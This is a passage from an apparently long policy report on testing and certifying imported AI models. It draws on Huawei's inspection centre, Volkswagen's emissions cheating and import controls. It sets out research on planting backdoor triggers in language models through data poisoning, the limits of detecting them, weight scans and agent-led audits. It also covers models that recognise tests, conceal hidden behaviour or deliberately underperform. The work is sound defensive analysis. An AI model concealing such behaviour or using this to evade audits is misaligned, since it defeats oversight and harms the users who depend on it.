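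By the end of 2019 the staff had matched eight builds. The board doubted that this would last, because Huawei treated each match as a special project and had not fixed its normal process. The staff also had to analyse five versions of one 5G base station, because Britain's four mobile networks did not all use the same version.

### The board's conclusions, year by year

| Report | Conclusion | Main findings |
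|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Risks "sufficiently mitigated" | GCHQ satisfied with the scope and quality of the centre's work |
| 2016 | Risks "sufficiently mitigated" | Huawei's code improving, but below good industry practice |
| 2017 | Risks "sufficiently mitigated" | Source code incomplete and builds not repeatable |
| 2018 | "Only limited assurance" | Code still not matched to equipment; support for an important outside component due to end in 2020 |
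| 2019 | "Only limited assurance" | Several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues; "no material progress" on earlier problems |
| 2020 | "Only limited assurance" | Significantly more vulnerabilities than the year before; limited progress |
| 2021 | "No overall improvement" in software quality | Huawei had fixed every vulnerability that the centre reported in 2020 |

The favourable conclusions of the early years deserve some suspicion. The HCSEC Oversight Board still judged the risks sufficiently mitigated in *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017), although it already knew that the staff had been reading incomplete code. Ernst & Young also had no major concerns in any of these years, but it was checking for interference by Huawei and did not assess the technical work.

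Still, staff paid by Huawei produced findings that embarrassed the company, so payment by the manufacturer did not ruin this arrangement. GCHQ's control over hiring and the NCSC's right to decide which products the centre examined probably helped. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* records that a contractual matter had limited that right in practice during the year, and the board insisted that this must not happen.

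The centre had much less power to make Huawei improve. British officials first demanded proper control of software versions in 2010. The centre described the remaining problems in 2016, and Huawei rejected its findings. In 2018 Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering, which the board called a budget for "as yet unspecified activities". After the 2021 report, the government published no further report on Huawei's progress for nearly two years, according to City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years*.

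### Why Britain excluded Huawei from 5G

In January 2020 the UK government decided to bar Huawei from the sensitive core of 5G networks, cap its share of the rest, and keep the centre running. Six months later it banned phone companies from buying Huawei 5G equipment after the end of 2020 and required them to remove what they had by 2027. Johnston reported that the reversal could delay the network by up to three years and add up to £2bn in costs (*UK 5G network faces three-year delay and £2bn extra cost*, 2020).

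The official reason was that the NCSC now doubted that it and the centre could provide enough assurance for some products. In May 2020 the United States had restricted Huawei's use of American technology and software to make chips anywhere in the world (NCSC, 2020). Huawei was already replacing American components, and the centre's staff expected to need more time to examine the redesigned hardware. In a summary of its analysis, the NCSC concluded that the sanctions had increased the risk to British networks.

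Politics also played a part. Meyer (2020), in *The U.K. is finally banning Huawei’s 5G equipment*, described the government as giving in to pressure from the United States and many of its own Conservative MPs. The oversight board said it had no input into the 2020 decisions.

### What the inspections could not settle

The board blamed the flaws on poor engineering, and the NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused them. Huawei (2019) went further and announced that the 2019 report confirmed its technology had no backdoors, which are hidden ways in that someone has added deliberately. The evidence doesn't support that, because the staff could not match source code to binary and so could not rule out that the equipment contained code they had never read. A spy could also plant a flaw that looks like an ordinary mistake.

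A suspicious-looking flaw is equally weak evidence of spying. The staff found places where Huawei's programmers had redefined a safe memory function so that it called an unsafe one. This made the source code appear to follow the company's security rules when the binary did not. The board thought some developers might be hiding bad practice, and a programmer trying to get past an internal check is at least as plausible as espionage.

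For the phone companies, whether a flaw was intentional made little difference to the immediate danger, because any attacker who discovered it could use it. Intent matters more for the future, because an inspection of this year's code cannot show what a company will put in next year's update or what its government may order it to do.

### Four levels of access to a model

An open-weight model presents almost the reverse of the problem in Banbury. The examiner has the finished product and can use a hash to confirm that a company runs the same one. But the closest equivalent of Huawei's source code is the training data and training program, which Alibaba has not published for Qwen. With a hosted model, the examiner normally has neither the finished product nor the training materials.

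| Access | What an examiner can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Skills, refusals, political slant and flaws in the code the model writes | Whether customers get the same model, and how it behaves without the provider's filters |
| Weights | The same things without filters, plus the model's ancestry, its internal calculations and the effects of further training | What the model learned from |
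| Training data and methods | Whether the data include test questions, planted text or another model's outputs | Anything the developer left out of the files it handed over |
| Staff and records | Earlier test results, known incidents, and who could change the data or weights | Whatever the staff conceal or never wrote down |

Question-and-answer access is enough for many tests. Its main weakness is that the provider may know which account belongs to the examiner and could give that account a more cautious model. Anonymous accounts reduce this risk. A provider can also give examiners more access than ordinary customers get, for instance by switching off its filters or revealing the probability the model gave to each possible next word.

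With the weights, an examiner can run as many tests as the laboratory can afford, without revealing the questions to the provider. The examiner can also fine-tune the model to see how easily its refusals can be removed, and record the numbers it computes as it answers. Researchers can interpret only some of those numbers, but auditors with this kind of access, which toy laboratories never needed, have had more success in finding planted faults than auditors who could only ask questions.

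Access to the training data would be of limited help because there is so much of it. The 15 trillion tokens in the earlier example are roughly 11 trillion words, which would take someone reading 250 words a minute without stopping about 85,000 years to read. An examiner would therefore use a computer to search for particular things, such as the questions from a benchmark. A search that finds nothing shows only that the text is not in the files the developer supplied.

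To prove that those files produced the weights, an examiner would have to repeat the training, which is binary equivalence again and costs far more. Training in the same example took about 2.9 × 10^24 operations. Repeating it on chips that each perform 400 trillion operations a second would take about 2 million chip-hours, or $4 million at $2 per chip-hour. Even if the developer were honest, the new weights probably wouldn't match exactly, because large groups of chips can add numbers in a different order each time, and the small rounding differences grow.

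A spot check would be cheaper. Suppose the developer saved the weights at 1,000 evenly spaced points during training. The examiner could pick 59 intervals at random, repeat the training from the start of each one, and check whether the result came close to the next saved point. This would cost about $240,000. If the developer had lied about the data in 5 percent of the intervals, the examiner would have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.95^59) of picking at least one of them. But if the developer had slipped harmful text into a single interval, the chance of picking it would be only 5.9 percent, so a spot check would probably miss a small, deliberate addition.

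Talking to staff can be quicker than any of this. At a meeting in Shanghai in June 2018, Huawei presented the process its engineers were supposed to follow for outside components. NCSC officials then picked OpenSSL and had specific searches run on the live development database. The results showed that the company allowed an unmanageable number of OpenSSL versions, including some with known flaws. Auditors who checked only paperwork, like those at the French implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse, would probably have accepted the presentation.

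Huawei accepted such visits because British phone companies were paying customers. Alibaba has no such reason to open its training records to American examiners, though a government could make deeper access a condition of selling a hosted service. Europe's AI Act requires less access. Developers of general-purpose models, including open-source ones, must publish a summary of their training content, which is useful background but far too general to reveal a planted document.

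### Trade agreements that protect source code

Some governments have promised in trade agreements not to demand source code from importers. Technology companies wanted these promises because they feared that officials would pass the code to local competitors. China gave them a reason to worry in 2014, when it drew up rules that would have required banks' suppliers of computer equipment to hand over source code. It suspended the rules the next year after foreign protests.

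Article 19.16 of the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement, which took effect in July 2020, is one of the strictest of these clauses. It bars each country from requiring access to source code owned by a person or company from either of the other two "as a condition for the import, distribution, sale or use" of the software. The ban also covers any algorithm expressed in that code, which the agreement defines as a defined sequence of steps for solving a problem or obtaining a result.

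Under an exception, regulators and courts may require a company to preserve its source code and make it available for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", as long as they protect it from unauthorised disclosure. A regulator investigating an accident caused by a Canadian model could clearly use this exception, but it is less clear that a regulator could use it to examine every model before sale. A government could argue that each examination concerns a specific product. The developer could reply that the article forbids routine demands before import, and that such a broad exception would leave the rule with no effect. The exception also refers to disclosure to the regulator, so a private laboratory would probably need to work on the regulator's behalf.

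The article's coverage of AI models is also uncertain. The program that trains a model is source code by any ordinary definition. Weights are that program's output, and training data are mostly text, so a government has a good argument that it may demand both. A developer might respond that the weights amount to an algorithm, but the article protects only algorithms expressed in source code. The article does not stand in the way of testing a model by asking it questions.

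The article would not protect Alibaba, because China is not a party to the agreement, although software owned by a Chinese company's Canadian subsidiary might qualify. The article matters mainly if a testing rule applies to every foreign developer, including Canadian ones such as Cohere. A rule for Chinese models alone would avoid conflict with the article but could conflict with world trade rules on discrimination. The agreement also lets each country take measures it considers necessary for its essential security. This exception is broad, but it would be awkward to invoke against customer-service software from a friendly neighbour.

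Other agreements give governments more freedom to require access to source code. The CPTPP, the main Pacific trade agreement, limits its source-code clause to mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure, so it would allow something like the Banbury centre. The agreement between Britain and the European Union confirms that its general and security exceptions can apply to certification procedures. In 2023 the United States withdrew its support for a source-code clause in World Trade Organization negotiations, saying that it needed room to regulate technology at home, but Article 19.16 remained in place.

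### How much access to demand

Developers have good reasons to limit examiners' access. Weights that cost many millions of dollars to produce can fit on a portable drive, and a thief who copies them gets the whole product. How a company chooses and prepares its training data may be its main advantage over rivals. The data can also contain personal information or copyrighted text, so disclosing it could lead to lawsuits. Each laboratory that holds a copy of a closed model is another place it could be stolen from. When a model's weights are open, only its data and methods are still secret.

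Examiners can reply that secrecy also hides carelessness. Huawei's source code was a trade secret, and it contained many outdated components that customers would have wanted to know about. Banbury showed that code can be inspected closely without being published. British security teams approved the centre's new building for sensitive work, and Huawei's headquarters separately approved it to hold all of the company's source code.

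A closed model could stay on the developer's computers while the examiner sends in tests and takes out only the results. Because the developer would control the machine, the examiner would need proof that it was running the right model. Some chips can sign a record of the software they load, and that software can check the hash of the weights. This could be enough proof if the examiner trusts the chip's maker and can show that customers get the same weights.

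It makes sense to demand only the access that a test needs. An examiner can measure political slant with an ordinary account. Testing a hosted model's hacking ability also requires the filters to be switched off, and checking where customers' data goes requires access to the provider's servers and records. The EU AI Act follows a similar principle for the few high-risk systems that notified bodies will assess. These bodies can get the training data where relevant and necessary, but the model's weights only after other reasonable means have failed.

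That order is backwards for a downloaded model, because the laboratory can get the weights but not the data. The certificate should state what access the laboratory had, so that buyers don't mistake a test of the weights for an inspection of how the developer made them.

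## Testing for hidden behaviour

Product regulators have already dealt with a product that behaved well only during its test. From model year 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that could detect an emissions test. Cars take the test on rollers in a laboratory, where the wheels turn but the steering wheel hardly moves. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during a test and reduced them on the road. Volkswagen and its Audi and Porsche brands sold about 590,000 of these vehicles, according to *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* by the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates these emissions.

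The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* notes that every vehicle sold in the country needs a certificate of conformity from the EPA, so the agency had certified these cars too. The fraud came to light because outside researchers measured the exhaust differently. In 2014 a team at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, put portable instruments in diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, their results raised questions about Volkswagen that led the EPA and California to the software.

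Yacobucci (2015) of the Congressional Research Service noted that on the road, the cars with 2.0-litre engines emitted 10 to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. The 3.0-litre cars emitted up to nine times the limit. Volkswagen later pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion. It paid another $1.5 billion to settle civil claims, including claims of customs fraud.

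Within a week of accusing Volkswagen, the EPA wrote to all manufacturers that its confirmatory tests would now include a search for software like Volkswagen's, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*. The agency uses these tests to check manufacturers' results, and it did not disclose the details of the new ones. Less than six weeks later, it accused Volkswagen over the 3.0-litre cars as well. Since 2017 the European Union has also required new types of car to pass an emissions test on public roads.

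Varied and unannounced tests worked well against Volkswagen partly because its cars polluted on almost every ordinary drive and ran cleanly only in the laboratory, so one trip with the right instruments could expose them. A model with a hidden behaviour can behave well both in the laboratory and in nearly all ordinary use, and misbehave only when it meets a rare trigger. Models can also recognise tests. According to Chow, DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional.

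### Why random tests miss a trigger

Sampling finds lead because the lead is present whenever a chemist tests for it. The trigger for a hidden behaviour may be absent from every ordinary sample, so the 3/n limit on the failure rate after a clean test gives no protection against a person who knows the trigger and types it in.

A short calculation shows how poor the odds are. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and the trigger is an exact sequence of three. The number of possible sequences is

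100,000³ = 10^15.

A prompt (the text a user gives the model) of 1,000 tokens contains 998 sequences of three. A million random prompts of that length therefore cover about 10^9 of the 10^15 possible sequences, so the chance that they include the trigger is about one in a million. For an even chance of finding it, the laboratory would need about 700 billion prompts, which would cost about $70 million to run at 10 cents per million tokens.

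A trigger becomes much harder to find by testing as it gets longer. A laboratory can try all 100,000 single tokens, but there are 10^10 possible two-token triggers, and a million random prompts would have about a 10 percent chance of including the right one.

Real triggers need not be random strings, which can make them easier or harder to find. A common phrase may turn up in a test drawn from real conversations. But a trigger can also be a topic, a date or a type of customer, with no fixed wording to search for. The tester also has to notice the response, and one insecure line in 200 lines of working code is harder to spot than a threat or gibberish.

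### How little poisoned text is enough

Someone can plant a trigger without controlling the whole training process. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights each. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The trigger they chose made a model produce gibberish, which is easy to measure.

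The trigger worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet the trigger was no less effective in it. Poisoned text made up only 0.00016 percent of that model's training text, or about one token in 620,000.

This result matters for imports because someone other than the developer could sabotage a model. Language models learn largely from the public web, where anyone can publish 250 documents. Alibaba or a developer in California could release a sabotaged model without knowing it. A test for triggers would therefore make sense for models from any country.

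The experiments had limits. Gibberish is a simpler behaviour than selectively insecure code, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, at about 3 trillion weights, is more than 200 times the size of the largest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text gradually weakened another planted behaviour, a switch from English to German, but deployers may not be able to rely on fine-tuning to remove hidden behaviour. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes earlier work by Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove planted triggers.

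### What cryptography can prove

The most pessimistic result is a mathematical proof in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022). The paper uses the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a program for approving loans. The company could leave a backdoor that lets a tiny change to any application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, reverse the decision. The bank may be unable to rule out such a backdoor, even though it can easily check that the program is accurate.

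Part of the proof uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. The company can build the backdoor so that finding an input that triggers it is as hard as forging a signature. An examiner who can only submit inputs and see the outputs will not find, in any practical amount of time, an answer that differs from what the same program would give without the backdoor. This applies to any classifier, meaning a program that sorts inputs into categories.

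Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a stronger result, that even an examiner with the weights and the training data can't tell the two programs apart. But they proved it only for two simple kinds of program. One is a network with a single hidden layer, while large language models have dozens. The proofs also assume that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

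No laboratory could therefore honestly certify that a program of this kind has no backdoor from questions and answers alone. The proof does not show that anyone has hidden such a backdoor in a language model, or that an examiner with access to the model's weights could not detect one.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, reached a more hopeful conclusion about triggers that enter a model only through the labels on poisoned training examples. Let V(x) be 1 if an input x is a trigger and 0 if it isn't. The attacker trains a model on m labelled examples. The finished model fails to react to a fraction ε₁ of triggers and reacts wrongly to a fraction ε₀ of other inputs. An examiner who has m similar examples can run the same training and use the resulting model as a detector. Its error rate is at most

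ε₁ × Pr[V(x) = 1] + ε₀ × Pr[V(x) = 0].

If the attacker's model misses 5 percent of triggers and reacts wrongly to 1 percent of other inputs, and half the inputs are triggers, the detector will be wrong at most 3 percent of the time. The examiner can learn any rule that the attacker can teach the model in this way. Kaneko found no exception in experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights each.

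Getting m examples of the trigger is difficult. An examiner might have them after an attack, when the victim can hand over its records, but not when a new model arrives for its first test. Kaneko's result also doesn't cover a developer who writes a backdoor directly into the weights or interferes with the random choices made in training. It is therefore more reassuring about an outsider who poisons Alibaba's data than about Alibaba itself, but importers tend to worry more about the developer.

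### Searching the weights

The million-prompt calculation assumes that the examiner searches blindly. Someone who holds the weights doesn't have to, because planting a trigger usually leaves traces. Microsoft's security researchers described three of them in February 2026:

- **Attention.** A language model calculates how much each token should influence the next one. When a trigger appears, a poisoned model concentrates on it and largely ignores the rest of the prompt. Its output also becomes unusually predictable.
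- **Leaked training text.** When the researchers gave a poisoned model only the formatting marks that begin a conversation, it tended to produce fragments of the text used to poison it, sometimes including the trigger.
- **Loose matching.** Part of a trigger often works as well as the whole. In some models, a single token was enough.

An examiner is much more likely to find a hidden trigger if the model also responds to inexact versions of it. For example, if any one token of a three-token trigger sets off the behaviour, the examiner has to search 100,000 tokens instead of 10^15 sequences.

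Microsoft built a scanner from these observations. It extracts memorised text from the model, picks out suspicious phrases and ranks them by how strongly they produce the three signs. It needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or its effect. Microsoft reports that it worked on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights and raised few false alarms. But the scanner needs the model's files, so it can't examine a hosted model from outside. It works best when a trigger always produces the same response. Microsoft found open-ended behaviour harder to trace, including writing insecure code, which is one of the more plausible forms of sabotage.

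Leaked text can be a weak clue when the trigger isn't a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. The researchers generated 512 short passages from the model without a prompt, and only one related to the backdoor. At that rate, 10,000 passages would contain about 20 relevant ones, and an examiner who didn't know about the backdoor would have to notice them among the other odd text the model produces.

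*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these comparisons, built roughly 800 backdoored models, with 1 to 70 billion weights each, and tested whether an examiner could recover the triggers. The examiner had the weights and knew which behaviour to look for, but had no training data and no clean copy of the model.

The simplest method did best. The researchers inserted each of about 24,000 tokens into some 150 prompts (about 3.6 million runs) and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. This was easier than a real examination because the researchers had put the trigger on the list of candidates and inserted it where the model had been trained to respond to it. More sophisticated methods, which built their own prompts, found general jailbreaks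 but never the trigger.

A token can also score highly without being a backdoor trigger. In one safety filter that Hughes and colleagues tested, 97 percent of random tokens changed the answer from "unsafe" to "safe", so a high rank was not evidence that a token was the trigger. Separately measuring how each token affects the link between the model's weights and its behaviour ruled out most of these false positives. No method worked on every backdoor. Some models turned hostile whenever a conversation concerned a certain public figure, and a token search is unlikely to find that unless the examiner already suspects that this person is the trigger.

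The newest method looks for a backdoor's trigger in the model's weights, without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, fixed a rule for reading the weights and then tested it on triggers designed afterwards, which guards against fitting the rule to the answers. The rule ranked one of the trigger's tokens first in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, though a method that misses up to 19 percent of similar cases could still produce that result. The two models tested were tiny by current standards, and the rule failed on harder backdoors, even though traces of the trigger remained in the weights.

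Examiners without access to the weights also have a few options. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) fed a model's answer back to it as the next question, up to ten times. The conversation drifted towards whatever the model had learned in fine-tuning, even when it began with a coffee recipe. Using 20 opening prompts per model, the method found backdoors in five of the six backdoored models, and 92 percent of its alarms were correct. Repeating the same question instead worked for only one of the 120 combinations of prompt and model.

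Opening prompts succeeded only 19.2 percent of the time. If that rate applied equally to every prompt and model, at least one of 20 prompts would succeed 98.6 percent of the time (1 − 0.808^20). The method missed one model in six, so the rate evidently varies between models, and more prompts may not help with the difficult ones.

### What an alarm is worth

A regulator using a detector that works well in an experiment could still accuse mostly innocent developers. Suppose the regulator scans 1,000 models, ten of which contain a planted trigger. If the detector catches 80 percent of triggers and wrongly flags 5 percent of clean models, it will flag eight of the ten models with triggers and about 50 of the 990 clean ones. Only about one in seven flagged models will contain a trigger.

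If a second method had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, using it to check the alarms would leave about six real ones and two or three false ones. But two scanners that rely on the same traces won't make independent mistakes, so a laboratory would do better to follow a weight scan with a test of behaviour. Refusing a certificate because of one alarm would be hard to justify, particularly if the laboratory could not make the model misbehave.

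The researchers in these experiments planted the triggers themselves, which is the only way to know the right answer. The detection rates therefore apply only to backdoors that researchers thought of. An intelligence agency with time and money can read the same papers and may think of others.

### Auditors who don't know what they are looking for

A trigger scan is useful only if the hidden behaviour has a trigger. In a broader kind of audit, auditors have to work out what, if anything, is wrong with a model. In a 2025 exercise, researchers gave a model the objective of exploiting flaws in how its trainers scored it, and trained it to conceal this. Four teams then audited the model without knowing the objective, and three found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues recount in *AuditBench* (2026). In another 2025 exercise, auditors who could only question the models failed to identify those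 that deliberately did badly on tests.

Human teams are expensive, and a team can't repeat a test once it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor and gave it 56 versions of an American model, Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours and had been trained not to admit it. One slightly favoured Russia's interests when it discussed policy. Another gave only praise to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else.

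The agent audited each model 16 times with each set of tools. It identified the behaviour in 35.5 percent of audits when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0 percent with the best tool. That tool had a second AI model write many varied fragments of text, which the audited model then continued outside the usual chat format. Tools for reading the model's internal calculations did worse.

This makes having the weights less of an advantage, since the best tool here did not use them. But many hosted services accept only properly formatted conversations, so an examiner might still need the weights, or the provider's help, to use that tool.

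Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the suspect model. Averaged over all the tools, the success rate ranged from 51.3 percent for the easiest group of models to 22.2 percent for the hardest. A laboratory would not know which group a foreign model resembled.

Sheshadri and colleagues counted an audit as a success if any of the agent's ten guesses was right, so a regulator should not read 58 percent as the chance of a correct verdict. A laboratory that sent Alibaba ten accusations, at most one or two of them correct, would soon lose credibility. All 56 models also had a hidden behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show how often the agent would accuse a model without one. But the auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger one would probably do better now.

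### Insecure code for customers in Tibet

The best-known evidence of hidden behaviour in a Chinese model comes from *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike. Researchers gave 50 programming tasks to DeepSeek-R1 and varied only the description of the customer, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They tried each task five times with each of 121 descriptions, for a total of 30,250 prompts. They ran the downloaded model themselves, so filters on DeepSeek's website could not have affected the results.

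The model produced vulnerable code in 19 percent of responses when given no description of the customer, and in 27.2 percent when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure. The model refused 45 percent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning the whole answer in its reasoning.

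The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Each description produced 250 responses, so 27.2 percent is 68 vulnerable responses, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. If the responses were independent, chance would produce a gap that large about 3 percent of the time. With 120 descriptions to compare, a few such gaps would be likely even if the descriptions had no effect. The stronger evidence is that the increases clustered around subjects that Beijing considers sensitive.

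An AI model also scored the responses, and it agreed with a human expert about which code was vulnerable in 91 percent of a sample of 85. Errors at that rate could make a real difference harder to detect, or create a false one if the scorer judged some customers' code more harshly.

CrowdStrike thought deliberate sabotage unlikely. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training a model to do so may have taught it to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with bad things in general. The code would then get worse as a side effect. Researchers have seen similar effects when training a model to misbehave in one narrow way made it misbehave in unrelated ways. The target also makes sabotage less likely, since a saboteur would presumably care more about American power stations than about a Uyghur community website.

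OECD's *Chinese AI Models Generate Vulnerable Code for US Users, Raising Security Concerns* (2026) reports a later finding, by the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, that is closer to what a saboteur would want. Four Chinese models, including Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek V4 Pro, wrote significantly more vulnerable code when the prompt said the user worked for the US government. This result too could be a side effect of political training, which may also give a model negative associations with the American government.

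### Which causes a laboratory could find

Insecure code can come from an ordinary defect, a side effect of training or deliberate sabotage. They call for different tests:

| Cause | Example | Most useful test | What the laboratory could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain defect | Insecure code for every type of customer | A large sample of ordinary tasks | How common the fault is |
| Side effect of training | Less secure code when the customer is in Tibet | Pairs of prompts that differ in one detail | Whether the details it tried make a difference |
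| Planted sabotage | Insecure code only after a secret phrase | Weight scans, followed by tests of behaviour | That it found a trigger, or that named methods found none |

Any official test should include paired prompts, because they cost little to run and need no access to the weights. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) matched 32 questions on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party with 32 similar questions on other subjects, and put them all to 46 models from 28 developers. The difference between a model's results on the two sets shows the effect of the subject, because a generally cautious model will be cautious about both. Chinese models accounted for most of the large differences, but Amazon's Nova also had one, of 38 percentage points.

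The same method needs larger samples for insecure code. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from p₁ to p₂ at the usual level of significance, a laboratory needs roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

responses for each description. For a rise from 19 to 27.2 percent, n is about 410, compared with CrowdStrike's 250. Testing 121 descriptions would take about 50,000 responses, which is affordable. Chance would still produce about six false alarms among the 120 comparisons, so the laboratory should repeat the suspicious ones with new tasks. On average, fewer than one false alarm would survive.

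The laboratory still has to guess which details to test. Tibet was an easy guess, because China's political sensitivities are public knowledge. A side effect involving a particular brand of industrial pump would be much harder to anticipate. Buyers can help, because they know their names, locations, customers and software. An electricity company could give the laboratory the real instructions it plans to use and ask it to repeat the same tasks with the company's name removed. CrowdStrike likewise advised companies to test a model in the setting where they will use it.

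The laboratory also has to test the version that the customer will use. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 answered questions on sensitive Chinese subjects differently from other models, but the version Amazon hosted did not. On sensitive American subjects, the two versions were almost indistinguishable. A laboratory that tested only Amazon's version would have reported nothing unusual, and its report would have misled a company that downloaded the original.

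These tests can't reveal a motive, and neither could the inspections of Huawei's code. Investigators with the power to demand answers uncovered Volkswagen's intent, but a laboratory has no such power over DeepSeek. A certificate depends less on motive, because a rule can limit how much worse the code may get for any group of customers, whatever the reason. A certificate is least useful against sabotage by the developer, because at best it could state that specified scans of a specified file on a given date found no trigger.

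## Matching certificates at the border and recalling what gets through

A test report helps a buyer only if the product that arrives is the one the laboratory tested. Port officials check this for toys, though they open very few boxes. AI models don't pass through ports, but a computer can check a downloaded file against its certificate more exactly than any inspector can check a toy.

### How officials choose which shipments to open

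Before July 2026, CPSC saw an importer's certificate only after its staff had picked a shipment to examine, so they couldn't use the certificate to choose. Since July 8, importers of most regulated consumer goods have had to file the certificate's data electronically with US customs before the goods enter the country. They can send all the data with each shipment, or enter them once in a CPSC registry and quote a reference number afterwards. One certificate can cover many shipments if neither the product nor the testing behind it has changed, according to PPAI (2026), a trade body for the promotional products industry.

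A CPSC program gives each shipment a risk score based on customs data such as the product's type, origin and value. The agency designed electronic filing to add the certificate's details to that data. Officials at a national targeting centre also flag suspicious shipments, and the ports automatically hold most of them. Inspectors also act on tips from customs officers and their own knowledge of particular importers.

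When inspectors examine a shipment, they screen the toys for lead with a handheld device and ask for the certificate and the test report. If a toy fails or the papers are missing, they may send a sample to CPSC's laboratory. Customs can then destroy the goods, send them back, or release them to an importer who agrees to fix them. Sometimes customs has to release a shipment while CPSC is still waiting for papers, because the port needs the space.

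Inspectors examine very few shipments. GAO's *Opportunities to Strengthen Oversight of Toxic Substances in Children's Products* (2026) reports just over 65,000 examinations of consumer products of all kinds in fiscal 2024, against about 140 million shipments of children's products alone. Even if inspectors had examined only children's products, they would have opened about one shipment in 2,100. If they chose shipments at random at that rate, an importer with 50 shipments a year would have about a 2 percent chance of an examination that year.

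Targeting improves on those odds, and inspectors examined 92 percent of the shipments that the national centre marked as high-risk. But that figure excludes dangerous shipments the centre overlooked. In August 2025, CPSC had staff at only 23 of 328 ports.

GAO was also worried about the quality of the new data. A 2018 CPSC study had found that shipments without a certificate were five times as likely to break the rules on lead and other hazards, so a missing certificate is a useful warning. But in January 2026, CPSC had no plan for dealing with importers who failed to file or for checking whether the data were true. Its officials said the details would be ready by July but could not show GAO any documents. Without such checks, an importer without a certificate can make up the data for one, and a missing certificate will become a weaker warning than it was in 2018.

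### Detention without examination

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates food, medicines and medical devices, can detain some imports without examining them. According to FDA's *Import Alerts*, an alert means the agency already has enough evidence to detain a product that appears to break its rules. *Industry FAQs for Import Alerts* describes three lists. The FDA can detain goods on the red list without examination, and goods on the yellow list get extra scrutiny. The green list names firms or products exempt from an alert, which is useful when the alert covers a whole country.

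An importer can usually free a single shipment by proving that it doesn't have the fault named in the alert. To leave the red list, a firm petitions the FDA, which considers the firm's recent shipments among other evidence. Those shipments have to follow the firm's normal pattern, so a firm that usually sends 100 pails every other week can't build up a clean record by sending five a day. A firm can lose its place on the green list if its owner, factory or procedures change.

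A regulator could run similar lists for AI models. If a developer's model failed a test for hijacking, cloud companies and government agencies could refuse its new models until it supplied evidence that they were safe. The rule about pails would also apply, because a developer should not be able to get off the list with good results on small models that nobody uses. A red list for a whole country would be much harder to justify. It would have stopped not only the DeepSeek models that did badly but also GLM-5.2, which withstood every public hijacking attack that CAISI tried. A green list would reduce this unfairness, but only if there were an agreed test for getting on it.

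### Forged safety marks

Lists and certificates fail if anyone can forge them. In May 2026 CPSC announced a campaign against counterfeit safety marks, which make a product look as if an independent laboratory has approved it. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CPSC Seeks Input on Counterfeit Certification Markings* explains that federal law already bans selling or importing a product with such a mark if the seller knew, or should have known, that the mark's owner had not authorised it. In *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Launches Crackdown on Fake Safety Labels* (2026), CPSC promised to hold cheats accountable, but its main new step was to ask the public how common the forgeries are and how to detect them. Comments closed on July 6. In late October the agency still had no date for deciding what to do, according to EconoTimes' *CPSC Casts Counterfeit Safety Marks as a Trade Fraud Risk*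 (2026).

A safety mark is easy to forge because it is only a picture. Certificates for AI models could carry a digital signature. The certifier would sign each certificate with a secret key, and anyone could check the signature with the matching public key. A forger without the secret key could not produce a valid signature, and changing one word of a genuine certificate would invalidate its signature. The signature would not protect against a laboratory that signs false results, like the ones CPSC dropped in January, so the certifier would also need to publish a list of certificates it had cancelled.

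### Tying a certificate to one exact file

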